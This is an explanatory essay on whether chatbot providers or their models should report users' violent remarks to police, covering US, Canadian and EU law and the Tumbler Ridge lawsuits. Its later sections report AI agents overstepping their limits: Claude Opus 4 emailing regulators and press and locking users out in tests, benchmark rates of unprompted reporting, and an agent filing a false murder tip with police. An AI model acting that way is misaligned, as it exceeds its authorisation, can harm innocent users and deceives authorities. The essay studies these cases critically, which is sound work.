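A warning shown in a chat is about that conversation, while a published rule applies to everyone. The warning lets the user correct a mistake immediately, for example by explaining that the message is a scene from a play. For the ex-partner message, a general statement that staff may read conversations about hurting people is probably less likely to end the conversation than a notice that the police might come.

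Hidden responses can damage trust even among users they don't affect. In June 2026, Anthropic faced a backlash for silently giving some users of its Claude Fable 5 model a weaker service on certain requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company changed course but would still downgrade some requests, and that it said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding work. The dispute was not about violence, and a weaker answer is much less serious than a police visit. But users who can't tell when a restriction applies to them may suspect it in every conversation, including the many where nothing has happened.

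Providers could measure these effects much better than Penney could. They know when news of a referral broke, they can count users on phones as well as computers, and they can compare conversations about anger or abusive relationships with conversations about cooking. If people wrote less about anger and abuse after an arrest made the news, but as much as before about cooking, that would be fairly good evidence that fear of being reported had deterred them. Providers still wouldn't see what those people typed into models running on their own computers.

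## What does the law require and allow?

In the United States and Canada, the law mostly allows a provider to report a user's violent remarks but doesn't require it to. Permission to report protects the provider if the user later complains that it disclosed a private chat, while a duty to report would make it answerable for not reporting. Legislators wrote most of the rules for email services and social media, and judges developed others for therapists, so lawyers disagree about which apply to chatbots.

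### Emergency reports in the United States

The main American rule is Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law. It bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from knowingly disclosing them, with some exceptions (Congressional Research Service, 2022). One exception allows a provider to give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay.

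An honest mistake doesn't break this rule, so a provider could lawfully report a gun message that turned out to come from a thriller writer. The words "without delay" are more restrictive. The exception is hard to rely on if nothing suggests that an attack is close, which may be one reason OpenAI's threshold mentions an "imminent" risk. The wording could also limit how far the company can loosen that threshold to cover accounts like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's, which it found months before the attack.

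Other exceptions might allow disclosure in weaker cases. A provider may disclose messages with the user's consent, and it could argue that users consented by accepting terms that mention the police. It may also disclose them when necessary to protect its own rights or property, an exception that could apply to a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

Reports to foreign police are harder to fit within the Act, because the emergency exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. The Brazilian and Korean cases both went through the FBI, which would fit this rule, though the news reports don't give it as the reason. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI may need another exception, such as consent, to send chats directly to the Canadian police as it has promised.

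### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Act covers two kinds of company. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Congress tried to define both broadly enough to include future technology, according to Lawfare.

A chatbot doesn't clearly fit the first definition, because the user is writing to the company's own computers and not to another person. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue didn't become a communication service by receiving customers' information through its website. The second definition fits better, since ChatGPT stores and processes what people type. But the Act protects that data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing, and a company that also uses chats to train its models may not meet that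 condition.

Many lawyers still expect the Act to apply. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots probably fell under both definitions. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably stops people in civil lawsuits from subpoenaing chats from OpenAI. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a federal agent's affidavit that treated OpenAI as covered by the Act.

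On 3 December 2026, however, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The dispute was about whether to keep the attacker's chats secret, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for police reports.

If the Act doesn't apply, neither does its ban on disclosure, so the provider wouldn't need an exception to report a message. It would be limited mainly by its own privacy promises and other laws. A provider could report the gun message either way, but whether the Act applies matters much more for the ex-partner message, which may not amount to an emergency.

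### What American providers must report

American law does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, and they can be fined if they don't. They don't have to search for it. The law uses the Stored Communications Act's definitions of a provider, so a chatbot company that fell outside that Act might not have this duty either, although OpenAI already sends hundreds of these reports a day.

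A reporting rule is easier to write for images of child sexual abuse than for threats. Possessing such an image is a crime, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. A violent remark is often lawful, and its importance depends on what the writer does next.

No federal law appears to impose a similar duty for planned violence. Several states have passed chatbot laws, but they deal with other problems. *Canada's Bill C-34* (Sookman, 2026), by a Canadian lawyer, lists the laws' common themes, which include telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting children and intervening when users may harm themselves. The list doesn't include reporting threats against other people to the police.

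### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In August 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist told the campus police and asked them to detain the student. Officers picked him up, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then asked the police to return the psychologist's letter, and ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes.

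Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. The student killed her that October, soon after she came back.

People generally have no legal duty to control someone else or to warn that person's potential victims. American courts make an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by a murder victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else.

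In Tarasoff v. Regents, the majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark, who dissented, expected patients to stop confiding and therapists to commit harmless people to hospital, because nobody could predict violence well. Edwards's study of homicide rates gives some support to Clark's first worry.

Calling the police about the student was not enough to save Tarasoff. A provider that read the ex-partner message could face the same problem, because officers might talk to the user, find him calm and leave without warning the ex-partner. Chatbot providers describe reporting to the police, but not warning the person under threat. A provider may not know who she is, so a useful referral would include a request that the police find her as well as the user.

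California later narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill some unnamed child there. Since 1985, state law has allowed therapists to be held liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

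### Is a chatbot provider like a therapist?

Some of the reasons the therapist was responsible also apply to a chatbot provider. Users confide in its product for months, its staff can read what they write, and OpenAI employs mental-health experts to help with difficult cases. About a dozen OpenAI employees read the Tumbler Ridge account and some wanted to call the police, so the company knew of a possible danger.

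But no one at OpenAI had met the user, diagnosed her or agreed to treat her. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and can call one in for another session, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and OpenAI's main power over them is to close their accounts. If running a service where people confide were enough to create a special relationship, an email company or an online diary might have one with every customer too.

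Treating every user as a patient would be a big step for a court, bigger than recognising a duty only after trained staff have judged a particular user dangerous. Even with that more limited duty, California's narrower rule for therapists would be a problem for the Tumbler Ridge families unless the chats identified a victim. The first account is publicly known to have described scenarios involving gun violence. The ex-partner message would more easily meet the requirement of an identifiable victim, since the woman can be identified even if the user never names her.

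The families may not need to show a special relationship. The general rule protects people from liability when they fail to prevent a danger, but not when they make it worse. If ChatGPT encouraged the attacker or helped her prepare, OpenAI's product added to the risk, and the families can sue over what the chatbot wrote as well as over the company's silence.

### The suits against OpenAI

By September 2026, 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting named OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police about the attacker's chats. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the newest claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026)).

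OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI argues that the witnesses and records are there and that the case raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools. The location also affects how much money the plaintiffs could recover, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

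Three days after that report, British Columbia filed its own suit in California (Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026)). That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the province's interests require a trial in Canada. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). It also accuses the company of designing an unsafe product (TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

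On 8 December, Corley ruled against OpenAI on secrecy and ordered the release of the chats, apart from passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley described ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems as "a central issue in these cases". CP24 also relays a Mother Jones report that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the attacker had made and advised her on improving it. If the chats confirm this, the claim about the product could be stronger than the claim about OpenAI's failure to call the police.

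In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed in Connecticut by her son, who then killed himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit also focuses on what the chatbot wrote, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her.

Two ChatGPT users have also filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that the company misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI could therefore have to defend itself against claims that it reads too many conversations as well as claims that it does too little about what it reads.

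### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a company acting for its own reasons. If Anthropic chooses to scan its users' chats and reports one to the police, the government hasn't yet searched anything.

That changes if the government is behind the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests for railway workers and left others up to the private railways. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted the results. A company can therefore evidently act for the government without a direct order. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable.

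Federal appeals courts have generally not applied this reasoning to reports of child abuse images, because the law requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. If a law made providers scan every chat for threats, that distinction would no longer apply, and defendants could argue that the government had searched millions of private conversations without a warrant or any reason to suspect the people in them. If a court agreed, prosecutors might be unable to use the chats at trial, even those of someone who was planning a murder.

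Even when a provider reports a user voluntarily, the police may need a warrant to read some of what it sends. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. If a provider's reviewers read one alarming conversation and then hand over the whole account, the police may need a warrant to read the rest, unless an emergency leaves no time to get one.

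All this assumes that users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats. Best Lawyers argues that the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* supports such a right, because the Court rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by handing data to a company. But Best Lawyers accepts that the decision doesn't settle whether the right covers chat logs. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a user who connects a chatbot to outside plug-ins may have a weaker claim, since more companies can see the data.

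### What Canadian law allows now

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must then tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay.

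That last condition would rule out keeping such a report secret for long. But another part of the same law lets a company give information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. That part doesn't require the company to tell the user. Whether a provider must tell the user therefore depends on which permission it relies on.

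Canadian privacy law probably didn't prevent OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025. No clear rule required a report either, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (2026).

### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would ban under-16s from having accounts on certain social media services and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, that would also have power over large chatbots.

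Section 51 would require a chatbot to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*) if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human being.

The bill would direct the user to a crisis service. Nothing in the quoted text would require the chatbot to send the conversation to anyone, including the police. Critics sometimes confuse the two. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, describes chatbots as having to refer conversations to a "service", and asks whether that could be the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

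The interruption could still cause problems. The boss remark literally expresses an intention to kill. A court would presumably read the section sensibly, but a company facing a penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue might interrupt every such joke to be safe. With the ex-partner message, the chatbot might have to stop just when asking a question could reveal whether the user has a plan. It's also unclear which crisis service is appropriate for someone who wants to kill a former partner, since many helplines deal mainly with suicide.

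The bill would require providers to publish digital safety plans containing "the criteria and processes, if any" that they use to decide when to notify the police, along with the number and circumstances of those notifications. Because of the words "if any", a company could state that it has no such process. Reporting to the police would not be compulsory, but a review after five years would consider whether to make it so.

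Parliament hasn't passed the bill. By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. After the bill passes, the regulator may take 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. An opposition MP attributed that estimate to the government (Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026)).

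### Should Canada make reporting compulsory?

Eby thinks it is unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report a danger. His attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026)). Giansante also wants enforceable reporting duties. She argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. She points out that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report dangerous patients.

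Banks are a better comparison than health professionals, whose duties vary. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal an accused man's plans to kill, but it was deciding whether he could speak, not whether he had to. The Court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of serious injury or death, and an imminent threat. This test is close to the threshold OpenAI already uses, so a law that copied it might change few of the company's decisions, though it would let an outsider check them.

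*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, accepts that Canada needs an independent regulator for chatbots. But it warns against starting with police reports, which raise privacy and constitutional problems and draw attention away from how companies design their products. A police report comes after the chatbot has replied, perhaps many times. If the chatbot helped plan an attack, making the company report the user wouldn't fix that.

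Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, sees chats as more like private messages or search queries than public posts. In 2021, Canada's government proposed requiring social media companies to monitor content and report quickly to the police. It dropped the idea after critics warned that companies would report too much and act as agents of the police. Geist doesn't see why chats should get less protection than social media.

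Hannaford objects even to Bill C-34's milder approach, because a company can't find every dangerous conversation without scanning all of them. That's true, although a model has to process every message to answer it, and the bill doesn't require a person to read them. His stronger point is that the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Duarte* (1990) that the state can't use an intermediary to get information it couldn't lawfully collect itself. A law requiring companies to scan and report conversations could conflict with that rule, much as it could conflict with the Fourth Amendment in the United States.

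Disclosure seems the more sensible starting point, as long as the plans contain real criteria. In five years, Parliament would have evidence of whether companies were reporting ten people a year or 10,000. In the meantime, though, a company could go on making bad decisions as long as it described its policy accurately.

### Article 18 in the European Union

European Union law already requires some online companies to report suspected crimes, though the duty may not cover chatbots. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, applies to hosting services. If a hosting company learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the authorities in the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers past crimes and likely future ones. A company that can't tell which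 country is involved can report to the authorities where it is based, or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

"Suspicion" is a much lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. If a reviewer thought the user who wrote the ex-partner message might well attack her, but not soon, the reviewer could have to report the message in Europe while leaving the same message unreported in America.

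The law defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition because it keeps past conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them. But people use a chatbot to get answers and may not care about storage, and the company's model writes half of the stored text. The objection about the model's writing seems weak for threats, since the user wrote all of the ex-partner message. One can reasonably argue that Article 18 covers saved chats, but a provider can't be sure until a regulator or court decides.

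The law doesn't let governments impose a general duty to monitor users, so Article 18 applies only to what the company happens to discover. National laws may require more. In Germany, failing to report a planned murder can be a crime if the person credibly learned of it while there was still time to prevent it. It's unclear how that would apply to a reviewer in San Francisco.

The table applies the main rules to the two more serious example messages, if each rule covers chatbots.

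| Rule | Ex-partner message | Gun message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US emergency exception | Reporting is doubtful without signs that an attack is close | Provider may report |
| *Tarasoff* duty | Depends on whether staff judged the user dangerous, or should have | Provider must act to protect the named person |
| Canadian emergency disclosure | Doubtful for the same reason as in the US | Provider may report, and must then tell the user in writing |
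| Bill C-34, section 51 | Chatbot probably has to interrupt | Chatbot has to interrupt |
| EU Article 18 | Provider must report if it suspects a likely attack | Provider must report |

### How lawsuits could change the referral threshold

The decision to report also affects the provider's own finances. Let *S* be the provider's average cost of not reporting a sincere user, and *M* its average cost of reporting a harmless one. By the same reasoning as for *B* and *C*, the provider saves money by reporting whenever the chance that the user is sincere is above *M* / (*S* + *M*).

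Suppose *S* is $1 million if victims can sue the company for staying silent, and $10,000 in bad publicity if they can't. Suppose *M* is $50,000 if harmless users can sue over a mistaken report, and $1,000 in staff time and lost customers if the law gives the company immunity. The table shows how sure the company would need to be before reporting a user.

| | Harmless users can sue | Company has immunity for reports |
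| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims can't sue over silence | 83% | 9% |
| Victims can sue over silence | 5% | 0.1% |

If a company could be held liable for staying silent but was immune when it reported a user, its threshold for reporting would be far too low. In the earlier invented example, even the flagged users whom reviewers dismissed had about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. With a threshold of 0.1%, the company would save money by skipping the review and reporting everyone the detector flagged.

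American law may already come close to giving providers immunity, since a provider that relies on the emergency exception in good faith has a strong defence if the Stored Communications Act covers it. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win on their claim about silence, other companies could fall in the bottom right cell of the table.

Banks already work under roughly this combination. American law punishes them for failing to report suspicious transactions and protects them from customers' lawsuits when they report them. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Most of them stay in a database until an investigator needs them, while a report of a planned killing can bring armed officers to someone's home the same day.

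Liability could also push a company to stop scanning its chats. The suits against OpenAI rely heavily on what its staff read and recommended, and a company that never scanned would have no such recommendations for a plaintiff to quote. If a company is liable for staying silent only when it knows about a danger, ignorance becomes an easy defence. Requiring every company to scan would remove that defence, but in the United States it could also turn the scans into government searches.

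A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. As California does with therapists, the law could hold a provider liable only if its staff had found a serious threat against an identifiable person and failed to take reasonable action. To keep companies liable for careless reports, it could also limit immunity to reports that a trained person had checked against the surrounding conversation and that included enough of it for the police to recognise a joke.

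Published thresholds would also affect lawsuits. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* warns that safety plans could help plaintiffs build class actions if a company's measures prove inadequate. Victims could hold a provider to a promise to report every credible threat, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise.

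## Should the model itself ever contact the authorities?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff decide whether to report a user to the police. The model has no part in that decision, and it can't contact anyone in an ordinary chat.

A model working as an agent can do more, because it carries out tasks with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line for controlling a computer. If a user sent the gun message to an agent that manages their email, the agent could write to the police within a minute, before any reviewer had seen the chat. Few people would object if the user had asked it to, but people disagree about whether an agent should send a report that nobody asked for.

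Researchers usually call these reports whistleblowing, but the word doesn't fit violent remarks very well. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from a definition in which someone with inside access to an organisation reveals its wrongdoing to an outsider who could put it right. Because a user who threatens a former partner isn't an organisation, they treat a report about a user as an exception to confidentiality, like a doctor breaking a patient's confidence, and keep "whistleblowing" for reports about the company behind the model.

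### The Claude Opus 4 test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how a model behaved in testing. In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company. A model receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation. In this test, they included instructions to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience, even when that conflicted with routine procedures.

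While working on a simple question from a simulated user, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from the US drug regulator, report three deaths as unrelated to the drug and destroy the original data. It emailed the regulator and a government inspector general, copying the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. It did this in a single turn, so the user had no chance to stop it. In the email, the model also offered the regulators testimony, as if a human employee were writing.

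Anthropic reported that the model often took drastic steps when it had access to a command line, its prompt included words like "take initiative", and its users were engaged in serious wrongdoing. In some tests it locked users out of their systems. Subtler prompts produced similar but milder behaviour. Anthropic called such interventions "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that they could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with prompts of this kind.

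Anthropic also used a classifier to search 414 test conversations with each of four models for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested.

| Model | Conversations with such an action | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 9% |

The classifier counted other drastic actions besides whistleblowing, and the testers chose situations likely to provoke them, so these figures aren't rates of whistleblowing. The comparison between models is more useful. Claude Opus 4 took such actions most often and went further when it did. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, took them least often, so newer models were not simply becoming more drastic.

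VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* covered the angry public reaction. Much of the anger followed a post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, and *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* attributes most of the anger to people misunderstanding the conditions. Bowman explained the behaviour appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* pointed out that the model had never reported a real company.

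This behaviour therefore posed little risk to people using Claude in an ordinary chat. The risk was greater for businesses, because a manager could easily give an agent an email account and tell it to take initiative, meaning only that it should ask fewer questions.

### How often do models report wrongdoing?

The developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench to see whether other models did the same. It gives models evidence of wrongdoing and various tools, then measures how aggressively they contact the FBI, the drug regulator or the press (Willison, 2025, *How often do LLMs snitch?*). Willison tried the test and concluded that "they pretty much all will".

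In *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?*, Martelletti reports that Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities in 90% of runs. xAI's Grok 4 did so in every run and contacted the media in 80%. Martelletti calls the prompt neutral but also writes that it told the models to act in the interest of public welfare, which is a fairly strong push toward reporting. Both models are more than a year old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

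Agrawal and colleagues built a larger set of staged scenarios called WhistleBench. As Slavkovik and colleagues describe it, a model counts as attempting to whistleblow if it sends information beyond the conversation without the user's instruction or approval. The recipient can be a government agency or a journalist, but also the company's own legal or audit team, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model often contacts the police.

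Agrawal and colleagues found that how often models reported people varied widely between model families. A prompt urging the model to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving the model a more complicated task lowered it, as did providing more tools and a detailed workflow. A company can therefore change how often its agents report people by rewriting their instructions, perhaps without realising it.

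A model can also affect reporting by advising a person, as a test from 2026 shows. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes how Claude raised a concern with the leaders of a simulated Anthropic. A simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes this among four failures by advanced models working as agents. Anthropic called it "clear misaligned behaviour", meaning that the model had acted against its developer's intentions. Lynch told the Bureau that it was an example of AI out of control even if the motives were ethical.

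Most of this research involves corporate wrongdoing, usually with documents that the testers wrote to look convincing. A violent remark gives the model far less evidence. The ex-partner message is one person's account of their own feelings, with no internal memo to confirm a plan. The harm would also come much sooner than in a fraud case, which might make a model more likely to act. So we can't infer from a 90% rate in a test about drug-trial data how often an agent would report the gun message. Researchers would need to test agents on jokes, venting, fiction and realistic plans, and count both the harmless and the dangerous users the agents reported.

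### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Askell and colleagues accept that such a report could be right in principle if the misconduct were severe and Claude had exhausted its other options. But they don't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, they consider mistakes too harmful, and society has no arrangements for receiving reports from an AI. They admit that the rule may stop Claude from reporting where an exemplary human professional would. Claude can still object, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has opened to it.

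OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the model from adopting goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" through, for example, whistleblowing or vigilantism. The rule applies however good the model's judgment is, and users and developers can't override it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want its models to pursue even the good of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. That objection would be just as strong if models became excellent at recognising real threats, whereas Anthropic would then have less reason to keep its rule.

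Both rules allow reports that someone has authorised. A school could presumably tell an agent to report threats to its safety team, since the agent would then be following instructions. The 2025 Model Spec also requires the model to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to limit side effects, including emails. In its example, a user is having trouble with a colleague, and the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own.

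OpenAI's revision of October 2026 doesn't seem to have changed much here. Mowshowitz found its philosophy similar and the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. Users can now override the rule on side effects, which he regrets. The new version also bars the model from getting round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so a model that isn't allowed to report a user shouldn't ask another agent to do it.

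### What could go wrong

An agent that reports a user usually has only the user's account. It can read the ex-partner message, but it can't visit the woman, ask the user's sister whether he has ever been violent, or check that the gun exists. Reviewers can't do most of this either, but they may be able to look at other chats, and they can discuss a doubtful case with a colleague and answer when a detective calls back.

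People can also stage evidence for an agent to find. Someone who wants the police to raid a rival could send him emails that look like replies to a murder plan, knowing that his agent will read them and might report him. Slavkovik and colleagues want any system for machine whistleblowing to include verification and protection against false reports and deliberate gaming.

On 18 July 2026, during automated testing, an Anthropic agent falsely claimed on the Philadelphia police's public tip website to have seen someone matching the description of a suspect in an unsolved murder. *Umetna inteligenca sama kontaktirala policijo in se zlagala o umoru* (Monitor, Slovenia, 2026) calls it the first recorded case of an AI sending made-up information to law enforcement on its own. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

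The agent's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). These rules don't clearly cover a public form that anyone can fill in, although a false witness statement in a murder case can do harm.

Bonifacic (2026) notes in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the tip seems not to have diverted any police resources. Luckily, the police system had automatically marked it as spam, but the same filter might also discard a true warning from an agent. The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. If agents send more false tips, officers will have good reason to ignore real ones too.

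The Philadelphia case shows that an agent can contact the police when nobody intended it to, and that its developer may take months to find out. It doesn't show how well a model can judge a threat, because no user had threatened anyone.

If a model with 800 million weekly users wrongly reported one in a million of them each week, police would receive 800 false reports a week, compared with about 15 referrals from OpenAI's staff. The mistakes would also come in clusters, because every copy of a model tends to make the same ones. If a violent joke became popular and the model took it literally, it could report thousands of people on the same day. A hundred human reviewers would disagree with each other, and at least one would probably recognize the joke.

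An agent also can't be held accountable for a mistake, whereas a court can question a human reviewer and an employer can dismiss a careless one. The provider should probably accept responsibility for whatever its models send, but that would give it good reason to have a person read each report before it goes out.

### When nobody else will act

One argument for letting a model contact the authorities is that it might protect someone in immediate danger. If a user tells an agent that they are leaving now to shoot their former partner, there may be no one else who knows. Anthropic took more than three days to report the San Francisco threat, and a review that slow would be too late to help someone who could be killed within the hour.

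We would expect a human who learned of a violent plan to do something. A secretary whose employer dictated a murder plan to her couldn't excuse her silence by saying he hadn't asked her to call the police. California law can hold a therapist liable for failing to protect a patient's intended victim. It also seems odd for a system that can book a flight without being asked to be unable to make an emergency call.

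One difference is that a secretary knows much more than an AI agent about a man who makes a violent remark. She has seen his face and heard his voice, she knows whether he writes thrillers, and the police can question her afterwards. An agent that has only a few typed lines is more like a stranger who finds an unsigned note. We would want the stranger to take the note to somebody, but we wouldn't want an automatic system to send police in response to every such note.

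Speed is a stronger reason to let the model contact the police, but its report would save very little time if provider staff could review urgent chats within minutes at any hour. Providers can pay for that, and it would avoid most of the dangers of letting models report people themselves. Staff can't review chats if the model runs on the user's own computer. An agent there might be the victim's only chance of help, but a user planning a murder could disconnect its email.

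Staff can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's leaders may have done when they rejected their employees' advice to report the Tumbler Ridge account. A model that could contact the police without the company's approval might have reported that account, but it could also have reported any of the harmless users the company had rightly decided to leave alone.

Limiting reporting to murder would also be hard. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss two examples from earlier research on machine ethics. In one, a smart speaker records people planning a terrorist attack. In the other, a smart house detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. Many people would want the terrorist plot reported but would be appalled by the call about marijuana, even though both devices would be acting on suspected crimes. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy at home and want governments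 to take a position on what such devices may report.

### Telling the user and leaving the police to people

Without contacting anyone, a model can tell the user it is worried, argue against violence, urge them to call someone who can help, and leave any referral to the provider's staff.

In response to the ex-partner message, the model could offer to help the user write to a friend or find a counsellor. If the user agrees, an agent could send the message or book the appointment. This brings in another person with the user's knowledge, and that person can do things a model can't, such as driving over or taking away the car keys.

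After the gun message, the model can ask the user to call the emergency number or let someone else call. A user who is frightened of what they might do may agree. If the user refuses or closes the chat, the model can do nothing more, and the named person's safety depends on whether the scanning system flags the conversation and how quickly somebody reads it.

Providers could strengthen that step by giving the model an official way to send conversations to reviewers. This would help when a separate classifier might miss the meaning of a long exchange that the model has followed. Slavkovik and colleagues propose something similar for wrongdoing by companies. Reports would go to internal compliance staff first, and only urgent ones could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. For violent remarks, a provider could adopt the internal step and let only people contact the police.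 Both companies' rules seem to permit this, since the provider would have authorised the channel. But a model that used the channel too readily could overwhelm reviewers with users' jokes.

Advising a potential victim differs from reporting a user. If the former partner asks a chatbot what to do about threats she has received, it should help her contact the police, and an agent can send the report if she asks it to. She knows the man and can judge the danger better than the model can, and the police can call her back.

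## Is it right to report someone without telling them?

A user whom a provider refers to the police usually finds out from the officers, if at all. Critics call this secret reporting, but a provider can keep three different things from the user who wrote the ex-partner message:

- **Monitoring:** the user doesn't know that software scans the chats and that staff may read them.
- **The approaching threshold:** nobody warns the user that their remarks are close to triggering a referral.
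- **The referral itself:** nobody tells the user afterwards that the provider has made one.

A provider can be open about monitoring and still keep a particular report secret, as banks do. Anyone can find out that American banks look for suspicious payments, but the law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

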